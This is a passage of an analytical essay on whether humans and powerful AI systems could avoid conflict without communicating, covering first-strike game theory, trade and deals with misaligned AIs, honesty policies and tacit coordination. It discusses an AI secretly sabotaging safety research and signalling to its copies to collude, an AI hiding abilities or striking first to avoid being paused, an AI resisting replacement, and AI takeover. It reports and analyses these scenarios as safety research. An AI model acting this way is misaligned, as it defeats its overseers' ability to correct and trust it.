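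A less crude model gives almost the same result. *Dark Forest Theory*, an online reconstruction of Liu's argument with computer-checked proofs, assumes that any attack kills with probability *s* and that a failed first strike draws a return attack. Waiting is then fatal with probability *q* × *s*, and striking with probability (1 − *s*) × *s*. The *s* cancels, so the threshold is again 1 − *s*, apart from an adjustment for the resources the strike uses.

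Suppose 5 per cent of civilisations are hostile and will strike whatever happens. A tempting model of the chain of suspicion assumes that a peaceful civilisation that puts the risk at 5 per cent will itself strike with a probability of 5 per cent. The total risk is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.75 per cent. Repeating the step gives 14.3, 18.5 and 22.6 per cent, and the risk approaches certainty, as Luo Ji's argument requires.

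However, if every peaceful civilisation would strike only at a risk of 20 per cent or more, and all of them know this, a 5 per cent risk stays at 5 per cent and none of them strikes. If 25 per cent of civilisations were hostile, all the peaceful ones would strike immediately. Schelling's multiplier needs a case in between. Suppose 15 per cent are hostile and a tenth of the peaceful civilisations would strike at a risk of only 10 per cent. Their strikes raise the risk to 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.1, or 23.5 per cent. That is above the 20 per cent threshold of the other peaceful civilisations, so they strike too.

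Even with only 5 per cent hostile, peace is not guaranteed. If A has no idea what a frightened but peaceful B will do and assumes a 50 per cent chance that it strikes, *q* is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5, or 52.5 per cent, and A should strike. If A expects B to wait, A should wait too. This is a stag hunt, in which mutual restraint is better for both but striking can be the safer bet. With 5 per cent hostile, and ignoring what A loses by striking, it is the safer bet whenever *s* is above 47.5 per cent. *Dark Forest Theory* also proves that when each side has only a slightly blurred estimate of *s*, both end up choosing the safer bet. Two peaceful parties can therefore destroy each other even though both understand the situation, which is the most convincing part of the case for striking first.

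### What words could change

A fears B because B may be hostile, or may be peaceful but frightened enough to attack. Talking does little about the first risk, since a hostile B would also promise peace, but it could greatly reduce the second. If both sides can say they will hold their fire, and each believes that a peaceful party would mean it, the 52.5 per cent falls back to 5 per cent, well below the threshold. Parties that cannot talk have to guess whether a peaceful party would hold its fire.

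They also have no way to explain accidents. In *MAD with aliens?*, Korhonen (2013) imagines a human space probe that accidentally damages a civilisation hiding in a system humans had thought empty. The civilisation hits back to prevent further "attacks". The Formics' first invasion was a similar mistake. Events like these raise *q*, and parties that cannot speak have few ways to lower it again.

On the other hand, an AI's silence is poor evidence of whether it is hostile. *Dark Forest Theory* finds that hiding is worthwhile under much weaker conditions than striking. It is enough that some hostile parties exist, that broadcasting makes a civilisation easier to find, and that extinction is bad enough to outweigh the benefits of contact. A peaceful party therefore has good reason to keep quiet.

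### What the attacker does not know

A mind that nobody can read is also hard to attack with confidence. Korhonen applies the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction (the "MAD" of the title) to aliens. Under this idea, neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Some American planners reasoned much like Luo Ji. In 1954, a Joint Chiefs of Staff study group briefed President Eisenhower on a plan to start a war deliberately, before the Soviet Union had enough thermonuclear weapons to be a real menace. The United States never started that war, and Korhonen gives fear of retaliation as a major reason.

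To escape punishment, an attacker in space has to find all the important targets, hit them hard enough, permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, and avoid provoking any third civilisation that might be watching. Korhonen multiplies the probabilities of these four outcomes. If any retaliation would be fatal, the product is *s* in the model above. The first two rows below use Korhonen's figures, and the others follow from the same formula.

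| Confidence in each of the four steps | Chance of escaping punishment (*s*) | Fear needed to justify a strike |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.815 | 18.5% |
| 90% | 0.656 | 34% |
| 80% | 0.41 | 59% |
| 70% | 0.24 | 76% |

Korhonen has good reasons to think that an attacker should have little confidence in a first strike. Even if the galaxy contained a million evenly spread civilisations, they would be about 200 light years apart. An attack would therefore arrive at least 400 years after the light that prompted it left the victim, which might have changed beyond recognition by then. A few survivors would be enough for eventual revenge, since 5,000 people growing by 1 per cent a year would become seven billion in about 1,400 years. (Korhonen says 700 years, but that would require 2 per cent growth.) The attacker might also misjudge the victim's strength, just as a sixteenth-century invader who saw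 the sails of pleasure boats off a modern resort might think that his war galleon had nothing to fear.

Korhonen argues that a risk of punishment close to 20 per cent should make any attacker cautious, but that depends on how dangerous waiting seems. An attacker that was 95 per cent sure of each step and put *q* at 25 per cent would still do better to strike. Retaliation also might not be fatal. Korhonen cites an estimate that the threat of losing ten cities is enough to deter the United States or Russia, but a government that expected extinction if it waited would accept that loss. The argument is therefore strong against attacking a stranger merely because it might become a threat one day, but weaker when there is already strong reason for fear. Korhonen also admits that aliens might regard exterminating others as a sacred duty.

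In Liu's story, the attackers strike because they can read their target. Earth holds off the Trisolarans, a more advanced species, by threatening to broadcast the position of the Trisolarans' planet, which would expose both worlds to destruction. As Zhang recounts, the Trisolarans study the people in charge of the broadcast and estimate Luo Ji's "degree of deterrence" at about 90 per cent. They estimate his successor Cheng Xin's at 10 per cent, and attack as soon as she takes over. If they had been unable to read her, they might have hesitated.

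A large difference in strength weakens these protections. *Dark Forest Theory* includes a simulation in which civilisations grow and reason by the paper's formulas. Civilisations that were not hostile by nature struck 68 per cent of those they found that were at least five times smaller than themselves, 1 per cent of their equals and none that were larger. They attacked the weak because it took little effort, and did so even when the simulation contained no hostile civilisations. The author chose the settings, so the percentages mean little in themselves, but the temptation to strike first is plausibly greatest when the target can hardly hit back.

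The distances between stars don't matter when the target is an AI, but a first strike could still leave survivors and witnesses. People can be fairly sure of shutting down an AI that runs in one building under its developer's control, but not one that has copied itself to machines they don't know about. Other AI systems might also be watching, and would learn how humans treat an AI whose mind they cannot read.

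### Reassurance without words

A party whose words can't lower *q* can still lower it through its actions. *Dark Forest Theory* suggests two costly signals, irreversible disarmament and gifts of resources. A party planning an attack has more to lose by scrapping its weapons than a peaceful one, and an observer with a good telescope could see the disarmament without knowing the other party's language.

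Opponents can also arrange their weapons so that neither has to hurry. Strategists of Schelling's time favoured missiles in underground silos and on submarines because these could survive an attack. A side that can still retaliate after being hit has less reason to fire first, and its enemy has less hope of striking first without suffering retaliation. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (2005, reprinted from 1960), Schelling argues that a country can work with its enemies on measures against surprise attack without giving up its own military policy. In the model, such measures lower *s* for both sides, so each can tolerate more fear before it strikes.

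In the essay *Gentleness and the artificial Other* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith retells two documentaries about trust between creatures that cannot talk to each other. In one, the filmmaker Craig Foster dives every day to visit a wild octopus, who is wary at first but before long rides on his hand. In the other, Timothy Treadwell spends thirteen summers filming and petting grizzly bears in Alaska, until one kills and eats him and his girlfriend. Foster had little to fear if he misjudged the octopus, but Treadwell's years of encouraging evidence did not protect him from animals that could kill him. An AI's good behaviour while it is weak may likewise reveal little about what it would do once it was strong.

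### Whether strangeness is a reason to attack

This leaves open where the number *q* comes from. The economist Robin Hanson complains that people who worry about AI get it largely from a general fear of whatever is different, and says "hate" is not too strong a word for their attitude. Carlsmith examines this complaint in another 2024 essay, *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* Hanson expects developers to make AI systems think and act roughly like humans so that they fit into human jobs, and expects laws and social pressure to restrain them as they restrain people. He also expects the values of future humans to drift far from present ones even without AI. On his view, fearing AI systems more than our own descendants would therefore be mere partiality towards our own kind.

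Carlsmith takes the worry seriously but replies that "not all fear is hatred". If Bob likes to murder people, wanting to keep him away from power isn't prejudice. Carlsmith also thinks Hanson moves too quickly from AI systems that fit into the economy to ones that share human values, and that Hanson assumes laws would still protect humans if AI systems held most of the hard power.

These replies are persuasive up to a point, but people know what Bob wants. All they know about an unreadable mind is that they don't understand it, so Hanson's complaint is strongest here. If *s* is 0.8, anyone who gave every such mind a 50% chance of attacking would have to attack them all. Something besides unreadability has to raise *q* above the threshold, such as evidence that an AI is misaligned or an earlier attack, like the two invasions Graff could point to.

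So far the model has also given no value to the victim's life, which is what Quara objects to in the case of the descolada. *Dark Forest Theory* includes a cost of striking, and a striker can count the wrong of killing as part of it. If *c* is that cost as a fraction of the loss from one's own extinction, the threshold rises from 1 − *s* to 1 − *s* + *c*/*s*. With *s* at 0.8 and *c* at 0.1, it rises from 20 to 32.5 per cent. If the striker thinks killing the other is half as bad as its own extinction, the threshold rises to 82.5 per cent, so the moral question can matter as much as the military one.

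### Aliens that people build

Comparing AI systems to aliens also leaves out, in Carlsmith's words, that "we get to build the aliens". Luo Ji's civilisations find each other by accident, across distances that make it almost impossible to check each other's intentions, and no authority governs them. *Dark Forest Theory* finds that peace becomes possible if the parties can verify intentions, if somebody enforces agreements, if defence is much stronger than attack, or if they deal with each other often and without long delays. People and AI systems already interact constantly, with delays of seconds at most. Courts can hold developers to account, and developers can test a system in thousands of staged situations and inspect its activations, though they understand only some of what they find. In *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*, on his blog Noahpinion, Noah Smith objects that Liu's argument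 also needs civilisations to be naturally hidden. An AI in its developer's data centre is not hidden. The sudden leap in technology is the part of Luo Ji's argument that applies best to AI.

An advanced language model trained on human text would know people well enough to avoid the blind fear that the Formics and humans had of each other. If humans are peaceful and the AI can tell, it has no reason to attack out of mistaken fear, and several steps in the chain of suspicion no longer apply. But an AI that understood people well would also notice if they were planning to strike. Carlsmith also warns that developers train AI systems to seem human-like, and that the systems may have incentives to seem more human than they are. Friendly behaviour is therefore weaker evidence in an AI than in Foster's octopus, which nobody had trained to seem friendly.

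People who control the machines an AI runs on can also pause it, keep a copy and examine it, a choice that Luo Ji's hunters lack. Pausing a contained system almost always works and is easy to undo, so even a slight suspicion can justify it. A capable AI might still regard a pause as an attack, and if it expected one, it would have a reason to hide its abilities or act first. Developers could reduce that fear without any conversation by building a visible record of switching systems back on after they pass inspection, though this would reassure only an AI that cared about running again.

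## The view that speech is what makes trade and deals possible

Two parties that leave each other alone lose whatever they could have gained by working together. For humans and a powerful AI, this could be a serious loss, because a party that profits from another has a reason to keep it alive. A common objection to hopes for such an arrangement is that humans don't trade with ants. On this view, ants are too weak and simple to have anything humans want, and if they did, humans would just take it.

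Katja Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argues that ants could do plenty of work worth paying for, but people have no way to tell them what to do and so don't hire them. AI systems can talk to people, so the lack of trade with ants would be a misleading guide to whether AI systems would trade with humans.

### Hiring ants

Ants could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of skyscrapers, drive other insects off crops, carry glue into cracks or look for smoke inside a wall. People can't get much of this work by force, because killing the ants would leave them with only some dirt and a few crumbs.

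Grace also calculates a wage for the ants. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants eat 2 kilograms, which would cost around $3 if they accepted sugar. Grace raises this to $5 because the ants would otherwise be out foraging. The estimate of their work is based on meat ants. A colony that takes three weeks to strip a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot carcass moves about 70 grams a day, which is probably more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. The ants could therefore sweep the cafeteria for about $5 a day, while light cleaning by humans costs around $35 an hour in the United States.

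These figures are inconsistent, because a colony that eats 2 kilograms a day has to collect at least that much, which is nearly thirty times the amount in the bandicoot calculation. Either a million ants could clear far more than one cafeteria, or the colony on the carcass was much smaller and would need less food. Both corrections make the trade better for people. A bigger problem is that ants already collect crumbs without being paid. People dislike having them underfoot at lunchtime, so a useful contract would have the ants arrive at midnight and leave by six, but people have no way to communicate those terms to them.

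Some exchange happens without speech. Farmers have used ants against pests since about the year 400, and certain ants guard caterpillars that feed them honeydew in return. But a farmer can only put ants where their habits are already useful, and the ants' own partnerships evolved very slowly. Speech allows two parties to agree on an exchange that neither has made before.

Alexa Pan raises a different difficulty in *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* (2026), published by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. People can lure ants to a spot with honey, but if they then take the honey away, the ants don't retaliate or refuse to follow honey the next time. Because the ants' behavior doesn't depend on whether people keep their word, people have little reason to keep it.

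Grace acknowledges that an ant may lack the memory and stable identity to uphold a commitment it made five minutes ago. The simplest trade would need very little of either. If people could tell ants that leaving the house immediately would earn them a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would gain. The cleaning contract would need much more of both, so "we can't communicate with ants" stands for the lack of several abilities. An AI that talks can lack some of them too, as a language model does if it keeps no record of yesterday's negotiation.

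### Being useful and being in the way

Grace argues that trade needs only a small part of the cleverer party's concepts, so an advanced AI might be able to trade with people even if it could not explain most of its thinking to them. People can't explain most of their thinking to ants either, but "Go over there and we won't kill you" contains no difficult ideas, and ants would benefit a lot from understanding it.

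That message also indicates what people would lose if an AI could not communicate with them. It could not ask for their help, even if they had skills it could use. If it wanted the ground under a town for a data centre, it could not tell the residents to leave. Builders who pour concrete over an ants' nest have nothing against the ants and would happily let them move out first. Grace argues more generally that a creature with no skills can still be worth something to a stronger one by getting out of the way, if it understands the request.

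How long people would have more than that to offer is a separate question. Humans can't do many of the things ants can, but an AI may eventually be able to do everything humans can. Grace expects people to remain useful in some niches for a while, because an AI could become very powerful before it could do everything.

The legal scholar Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, whose work on war came up earlier, are more optimistic. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) relies on comparative advantage, the economic principle that you can gain by hiring someone who is worse than you at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can either do research worth $1,000 or inspect five pipes, while a person can inspect one. Each pipe the AI inspects costs it $200 worth of research, so it gains by paying a person anything less than $200 per pipe.

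But the argument depends on the AI's time being scarce. If the AI could run another copy of itself for $10 an hour, and the copy inspected five pipes an hour, a person would have to work for less than $2 a pipe to compete. Comparative advantage might still leave people with something to sell, but it doesn't guarantee that they could live on what they earned.

### Creatures that cannot make their resentment felt

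The opposing view is that power and goals settle how the strong treat the weak, and speech hardly matters. It appears in *Of Justice*, part of a 1751 book, where the philosopher David Hume imagines a rational species that lives among humans but is so weak in body and mind that it could never make them feel its resentment. Hume thinks humans ought to treat such creatures gently but would owe them no justice. The creatures could own nothing, because humans would never suffer for taking their possessions, and "our compassion and kindness" would be their only protection.

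Hume's creatures are rational and obey commands, so they can presumably understand speech, but this gives them no rights. It might even make their position worse. Grace is right that nobody can seize an ant's labour by force, but this is partly because nobody can threaten an ant. People who understand language can be made to work by threats, and slave owners relied on this for centuries. "Go over there and we won't kill you" is an order as much as an offer. Being able to talk could therefore make humans worth keeping alive while still leaving them unfree.

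Hume's real examples are more mixed than his imaginary one. He thinks animals fit it. He writes that Europeans in America imagined their superiority put them in the same position towards the native inhabitants, and threw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. Being able to talk to each other did not prevent this. But Hume also says that men in many countries treated women as slaves and had the physical strength to keep them that way, yet women could commonly break up this alliance of men by their "insinuation, address, and charms". The account is patronising, but it describes a weaker party that gained rights largely by talking.

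Hume also expects the boundaries of justice to widen when separate societies find it useful to deal with each other. If people were useful to an AI, his argument would no longer count against them, so he and Grace disagree less than they first seem to.

Goldstein similarly limits his own theory of war. He remarks that bargaining models don't apply to humans who step on ant-hills, because the losses from conflict shrink as the difference in power grows. If an AI could defeat humanity while losing only a thousandth of the resources, a peace deal would save only that thousandth, and the AI might not bother to discuss it. Trade can offer the AI more because it creates new value instead of dividing existing resources, but only if living humans produce more than the AI could make from the land and energy they use.

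Even a far stronger party doesn't always take everything. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) uses a simple model to argue that a greedy superintelligence would stop short of full predation "under surprisingly weak conditions". The paper draws on old ideas about how people restrain a powerful ruler. A ruler who takes a share of what subjects produce loses by ruining them. Subjects who can move to a rival's territory are harder to rob, and a robber who advances them goods on credit has to leave them alive to collect the debt.

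These restraints depend on speech to different degrees. Beekeepers take a share of the honey and look after the hive without telling the bees anything. A debt depends more on speech, because the borrower has to know what it owes and when. An AI that couldn't communicate might keep humans roughly as people keep bees, if it needed something they already produced, but it could hardly lend to them.

### A little kindness

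In Hume's account, the weak can rely only on the kindness of the strong if they have nothing to sell. In 2023, the AI safety researchers Nate Soares and Paul Christiano debated how much kindness to expect from an AI. Soares holds that wanting other minds to get what they want is itself a human value, and that an AI will lack it unless somebody works out how to instill it. On his view, an alien ant-queen would not wish people well just because they wished her well.

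Christiano objected to the further idea that an AI would care so little about humans that it would kill them all for their atoms. Humans care slightly about what weaker creatures want, and an AI with even a little of the same concern might leave people a trillionth of the universe's resources, which would be plenty. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about one half.

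Soares doubted that even real kindness would turn out well. He argued that humans with the power to satisfy all fish might prefer to raise them into beings that understood friendship, and the fish might not see this as a favour. Christiano answered that the better comparison is a weaker species that can communicate clearly and that humans have no reason to kill. Most people trying to help such creatures, he said, would ask them, notice that they didn't want to die, and not kill them. Another participant pointed out that anybody unsure how to help could leave the creatures alone, which takes no conversation. Someone else asked why an AI with a trace of kindness wouldn't also have a trace of cruelty.

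Speech has a supporting role in Christiano's argument. It doesn't create goodwill, and a cruel AI could use what people told it to hurt them more precisely. But someone who means well can still kill out of ignorance, as happened to Pipo on Lusitania. A well-meaning AI that could not ask people what they wanted would be dangerous in a way that an AI with the same goals that could talk to them would not.

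### What the two sides could offer

Some researchers have begun to work out how to make deals with misaligned AI systems. Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris published the best-known proposal, Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, in 2025. A *schemer* is, roughly, a misaligned AI that works against its developers while appearing to cooperate. An early schemer has at most about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control over the future.

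The paper illustrates the idea with a story set in 2028. An AI called CoCo-Q has automated a company's software engineering. It would like to seize power but knows it's too weak, so it does most of what people ask and quietly sabotages safety research where nobody can easily check. In December the company deploys a stronger misaligned model, CoCo-R, and an AI takeover follows. According to the paper, a deal with CoCo-Q could have prevented this.

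CoCo-Q could have demonstrated that it was misaligned, stopped its sabotage, reported security holes, revealed the signals its copies used to collude, and done honest research. In return, the humans would have donated money to a foundation whose trustees represented its interests. The trustees might have spent the money on a cause the AI favoured, or on computing time for it to think about what it wanted. Most of the money would have stayed in escrow until people could establish whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

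CoCo-Q might have accepted because its other options were poor. It could help a later AI take over, but that AI would probably have different goals and might see no reason to reward it. The two could not agree on terms beforehand because the later AI did not exist yet, so each would have to guess what the other would do. Humans could make CoCo-Q an offer in plain language, and the two sides could put the terms in writing. This is probably the clearest example of speech giving humans an advantage over a rival.

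An AI with a good chance of taking over would be much harder to make a deal with, since humans might have to offer it a large share of the future. A schemer that had modest wants, or cared about something people could easily provide, would be easier to satisfy. A comment on *making deals with early schemers* suggests that the most valuable thing humans would gain from a deal is learning that the AI is misaligned. That discovery might scare them out of using the AI widely, which would lose them some of the other benefits.

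### Why an AI would doubt the offer

Developers test AI systems in invented situations, some of which look just like real ones. If a company staged 99 fake offers for every real one and its AI could not tell them apart, the AI should put the chance that a given offer was real at 1 per cent. Confessing would then be foolish, because even if the offer was fake and the AI was never paid, the company could use the confession as a reason to retrain the AI or stop using it. By default, the humans would also remember the negotiation, while the AI would forget it.

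Developers also choose what an AI reads, so they can train it on documents about events that never happened. Pan cites research in which this method implanted plausible false beliefs reasonably well. An AI can't sue anybody, and even if the money arrived in an account it controlled, a bank, a government or the company itself might take it away, and few people would object.

More eloquent promises would not solve any of this, because they would reach the AI through the same channel as fake ones. They would be cheap talk, like an AI's claims about its own strength.

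### Making a promise worth believing

In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden suggests rules that would make lying about deals rarer and easier to recognise. Companies would list the situations in which they might want to bargain honestly with AI systems, and then stop staging fake versions of them. They could still test the systems with other invented scenarios, such as tempting chances to break the rules.

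Under Finnveden's second rule, the company would promise never to lie to an AI when a fixed piece of text, an "honesty string", was present, and would delete that text from anything ordinary users typed. A secret cryptographic key may be no safer than the string. Finnveden knows of no way for a language model to check a key in its own calculations, so the model would have to trust outside software, which humans also control.

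Under the third rule, people would later compensate an AI that had helped them at its own expense, perhaps because they had deceived it, and would share some of the benefit with it. An AI that believed this would have a reason to treat an offer as genuine even if it might be false. Finnveden hopes that future investigators, with the help of aligned AI systems, could work out what had happened and what each AI was owed.

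Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* turns these ideas into rules a company could adopt. Only designated administrators could use the honesty markers, and the company would log every use. A compliance officer would review the log and publish a report each quarter. The company would protect whistleblowers and try to include internal records about the policy in its training data. It would also keep the settings of every model it had deployed so it could compensate those models later.

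The draft makes two exceptions. False statements may appear between the markers in the text a model first learns from, because that text includes public discussion of the policy. The company may also test some models with false statements between the markers if it has taught those models not to rely on them. Forethought acknowledges that the policy limits research, because researchers learn a lot about an AI by watching it in strange invented situations and can't study the ones they rule out. But if they ruled out none, an AI might reasonably wonder whether the honesty policy was itself part of an experiment.

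That worry is hard to answer with a document, but Pan thinks the AI systems most worth bargaining with could partly answer it for themselves. An AI that did research on AI would know a good deal about how well people could implant beliefs in a model, so it could judge whether a given piece of evidence would be harder to fake than to provide honestly. It might also reason that if humans had deceived it about everything, nothing it did would matter much, so it should act as though the world were roughly what it seemed. But Pan concedes that developers could have falsified the AI's research too, and that present AI systems have no source of information that their developers couldn't tamper with.

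Avoiding long-term promises may be easier. The humans could pay immediately and irreversibly for something they could check on the spot. Stastny and his co-authors also want companies to build up a record of such payments. Past payments are better evidence than a promise, although the AI still needs a way to find out that they took place.

### When distrust uses up the gains

A deal does not require complete trust, but doubt narrows the range of payments that both sides will accept. Suppose that an AI's help is worth 10 to the humans, and that helping means giving up something worth 2 to the AI. With perfect trust, any payment between 2 and 10 suits both. Now suppose that each side sees only a 50 per cent chance that the other will do its part, and that the humans have to pay before they can check the AI's work. The AI wants at least 4, and the humans will pay at most 5. If the chance falls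 to 40 per cent, the AI wants at least 5 and the humans will pay at most 4, so there is no deal, although honest partners would have gained a lot from one.

Pan therefore thinks that earlier writers focused too much on human credibility and too little on whether the gains were large to begin with. If AI abilities grew quickly, there might be only a short time between an AI that people could control without paying it and one that wanted more than they could give. The people making the offer might also lack authority. A research group can't promise an AI a share of the distant future, and a company can't bind its government.

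The AI may be an unreliable partner too. It might lie, and a model can also agree to a deal in one conversation and act in another as if the deal had never been made. To address this, developers could put a summary of the deal at the start of later conversations or train the model on records of the negotiation. How much the inconsistency matters depends on what developers want from the deal. One copy can provide evidence of misalignment in a single conversation. Honest research may take many copies working for months, and people might be unable to judge the results. A promise not to seize power is worth little unless nearly every copy keeps it for a long time.

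### Trade under law

Salib and Goldstein want the law to create the trust that company promises don't. Today an AI is property, and its owner may alter or delete it at will. For example, a company whose AI shares 40 per cent of its goals would want to replace it with one that shares 80 per cent. The AI would have a reason to resist, and governments would side with the company. Each side can attack or ignore the other, which Salib and Goldstein argue puts them in a prisoner's dilemma. Threats of punishment would hardly help, because an AI that already expects to be deleted has little to lose.

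Salib and Goldstein object to giving AI systems a right not to be switched off. They argue that people could not credibly promise to respect it as the AI systems grew stronger, and that it would benefit the AI only at human expense. The payoffs in the first section's prisoner's dilemma illustrate the second problem. If both sides keep the peace, each gets 3, while a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5. Each side would therefore need more than 5 from peace to prefer it, but peace yields only 6 in total, which is too little to give both sides more than 5.

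Trade can solve this problem because it increases the total value available to both sides. Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which companies already have. People might, for example, provide computing power in return for a cure for a cancer. A single treaty in which each side promised not to destroy the other would be useless, because a side that had been destroyed could not sue. But courts can enforce small contracts, and a long series of them would make each side too valuable for the other to destroy.

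Suppose that these contracts were worth an extra 4 to each side over the years, but only if neither attacked. Each side would then get 7 from mutual peace and still get 5 from attacking a peaceful opponent, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If A thinks B will keep the peace with probability *p*, A can expect 7*p* from keeping the peace and 5*p* + (1 − *p*) from attacking, so A should keep the peace when *p* is above one third. If the contracts were worth an extra 20, any *p* above about 5 per cent would be enough. War is still possible, but reassurance can now help to prevent it.

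Property would also give an AI something courts could take away as punishment for fraud or violence. But an AI might use its earnings to become strong enough to ignore the courts. Salib and Goldstein reply that trade would reduce the incentive to do so, though they accept that their proposal may not restrain an AI that could reliably overpower humanity and needed nothing from it. Future wealth is also a weak incentive for an AI that expects people to confiscate its property. Pan suspects that people would defend an AI's property less readily than a human's, because they would not expect their own to be taken next.

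### An AI that cannot receive an offer

All of these proposals are about AI systems that already talk fluently, and their designers spend almost no time on translation. They worry about whether the parties would believe each other, whether there is enough to gain, and whether an AI would stick to what it had agreed. Being able to talk doesn't solve these problems, but without it the parties would never get far enough to face them. If nobody could tell CoCo-Q about the foundation, it would go on sabotaging research even if the money was available and every trustee was honest.

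Such a deal requires the AI to understand an offer, but not to reply. Pan mentions incentives that people could set up without negotiating, such as a refuge with an allowance for scheming AIs that had escaped from their developers and would rather retire than take over. An AI that could read but not write might accept by turning up at the refuge. A trustee could also sign contracts for a silent AI, as a guardian does for a small child, if interpretability researchers could find out from its activations what it wanted. But a reward can't influence an AI that doesn't know about it. So deals would be impossible only with an AI that has no channel to people, or that shares neither a code nor concepts with them.

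How much an inability to bargain would matter depends on the AI's power. People can control a weak AI without offering it anything, and one that could easily take everything might refuse to bargain even if it could communicate. The inability would matter most with an AI between these extremes, strong enough to do serious damage but not confident of winning, because such an AI could most plausibly be persuaded to accept a deal.

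## The view that cooperation needs no communication

People who cannot make a deal sometimes act as if they had made one. Two cyclists riding toward each other on a narrow path usually both swerve to the side their country drives on, without saying anything. If humans and an AI could keep out of each other's way like this, it would matter much less that they could not talk.

Two parties can cooperate without exchanging messages in at least four ways. They can settle on a solution that stands out to both, repay each other's acts in kind, reason that the other will think as they do, or find out by trial and error what works. But each way requires something in place of speech, and an AI as foreign as a varelse might not have it.

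### Lines that both sides can see

A *focal point* is a solution that stands out to all parties, so they can settle on it without talking. Schelling gave this idea its first informal tests. In one, three people had to write the letters A, B and C in the same order to win a prize, and could not confer. With six possible orders, three people choosing at random would all agree about once in 36 tries. But 9 of 12 people in the first role, 10 of 12 in the second and 14 of 16 in the third wrote ABC, so a random trio of them would have won about 55 per cent of the time. The rules did not favour ABC, but everybody had learned the same alphabet and expected the others to think of it.

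*Focal points in experimental bargaining games* reports that later experimenters have widely replicated Schelling's results in games where every solution is equally good for all the players. But enemies usually want different solutions, and *Focal Points and Payoff Information* found that focal points help less in such games.

Schelling nevertheless thought that focal points keep many wars limited. In the Korean War, China and the United States fought over a third country and left each other's territory alone. Armies stop at a coastline or refrain from using gas because each expects the other to see the same line. Goldstein treats the choice between limited and total war as a stag hunt:

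| | AI limits the war | AI fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Humans limit the war | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
| Humans fight a total war | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

If humans think the AI will limit the war with probability *p*, limiting it is worth 0.4*p* to them, and total war is worth 0.3*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*), or 0.1 + 0.2*p*. Limiting the war is therefore better for them at *p* = 0.6 (0.24 against 0.22) but worse at *p* = 0.4 (0.16 against 0.18). It is the better choice only when each side thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. A line that both sides recognise can raise *p* above one half without any communication between them.

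Goldstein argues that most of these lines would not exist between humans and AI systems. If any AI can fight, there may be no AI civilians for humans to spare in return for the lives of their own. AI systems may have no cities or farmland, and their data centres may be inside human cities, where humans could not attack them without killing people. Distance usually weakens an attacking army, but it might not weaken an AI. The distinction between ordinary and biological weapons would also mean little to an AI that germs cannot hurt.

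This argument requires that both sides notice the same line and that each loses something if the other crosses it. Language models meet the first requirement better than one might expect. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, and measured how often two randomly chosen players would give the same answer. When told to coordinate, the models in the main comparison did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, which depended more on culture. They tended to pick whatever was in the middle. Asking them for the answer most culturally relevant to humans closed the gap. Longer reasoning did not close it, and one model often reasoned its way to the first option in a shuffled list.

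Models that agree with each other do not necessarily agree with people, so another of the paper's tests is more relevant. In a bargaining game, two players separately decide which of them owns each disc on a board. If they agree, the owner gets the disc's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. Aharon and colleagues matched two models with the recorded choices of university students. The larger model disputed few discs and averaged about 28.5 points, while the students it was matched with averaged 32. The stakes were small and the board was visible, but the result suggests that an AI trained on human text can often guess how people will divide things.

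An AI trained only on power-grid signals would have no reason to know that a river is a good place to stop. It might still recognise choices that stand out regardless of culture, such as an equal split or the one red square among three blue ones.

Recognition does not meet the second requirement, because an AI may understand why people want to protect their cities without having any cities of its own. Goldstein therefore suggests giving AI systems something to lose, perhaps a territory such as Antarctica or a class of clearly civilian AI systems. Goldstein also borrows an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, who in 1955 proposed publishing "price lists" for acts of war. A list might pair each human city with the computing cluster that humans would destroy if an AI destroyed that city. But a price list is a form of communication, so it would be useless against an AI that could not read it.

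### Truces between the trenches

Parties can also cooperate by responding to each other's actions. In *tit for tat*, a player cooperates at the first meeting and afterwards does whatever the other player did last time. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. If there is a 90 per cent chance of another round after each one, the players can expect ten rounds in all. Against tit for tat, a player who always cooperates can then expect a total of 30. A player who always defects can expect 14, from 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine. If the chance of another round is only 40 per cent, the defector can expect about 5.7 and the cooperator 5. So if the players expect enough future rounds and each can see what the other did, cooperating can be the better choice even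 though neither has promised anything.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod, in *Excerpts from The Evolution of Cooperation*, finds this pattern on the Western Front in the First World War. Battalions of about a thousand men faced each other for long periods, 100 to 400 yards apart. In many sectors they hardly tried to kill each other, and a visiting British staff officer was astonished to see German soldiers strolling about within rifle range. The earliest truces may have begun at mealtimes, when both sides fetched their rations after dark and nobody fired. Others began when the weather was too bad for fighting and continued after it improved.

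In some early truces, soldiers shouted terms to each other or marked off a safe area with a flag. The high commands court-martialled several men and punished whole battalions, which soon made such truces rare. Silent truces lasted longer because generals could not easily tell who was missing on purpose. One unit kept a coil of German wire and sent a piece to headquarters whenever it had to prove it had been on patrol.

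But the two sides in these truces did communicate, without words, through signals that each could interpret. German snipers showed the British what they could do to a man by firing at one spot on a cottage wall until they had cut a hole. A British gun fired at the same target at seven every evening, so punctually that the Germans could set their watches by it and some crept out to see the shell burst. Each side understood the other because their lives were so alike. In the summer of 1915 a British soldier remarked that it would be child's play to shell the road the Germans used to bring up food, and that the Germans would then do the same to the British.

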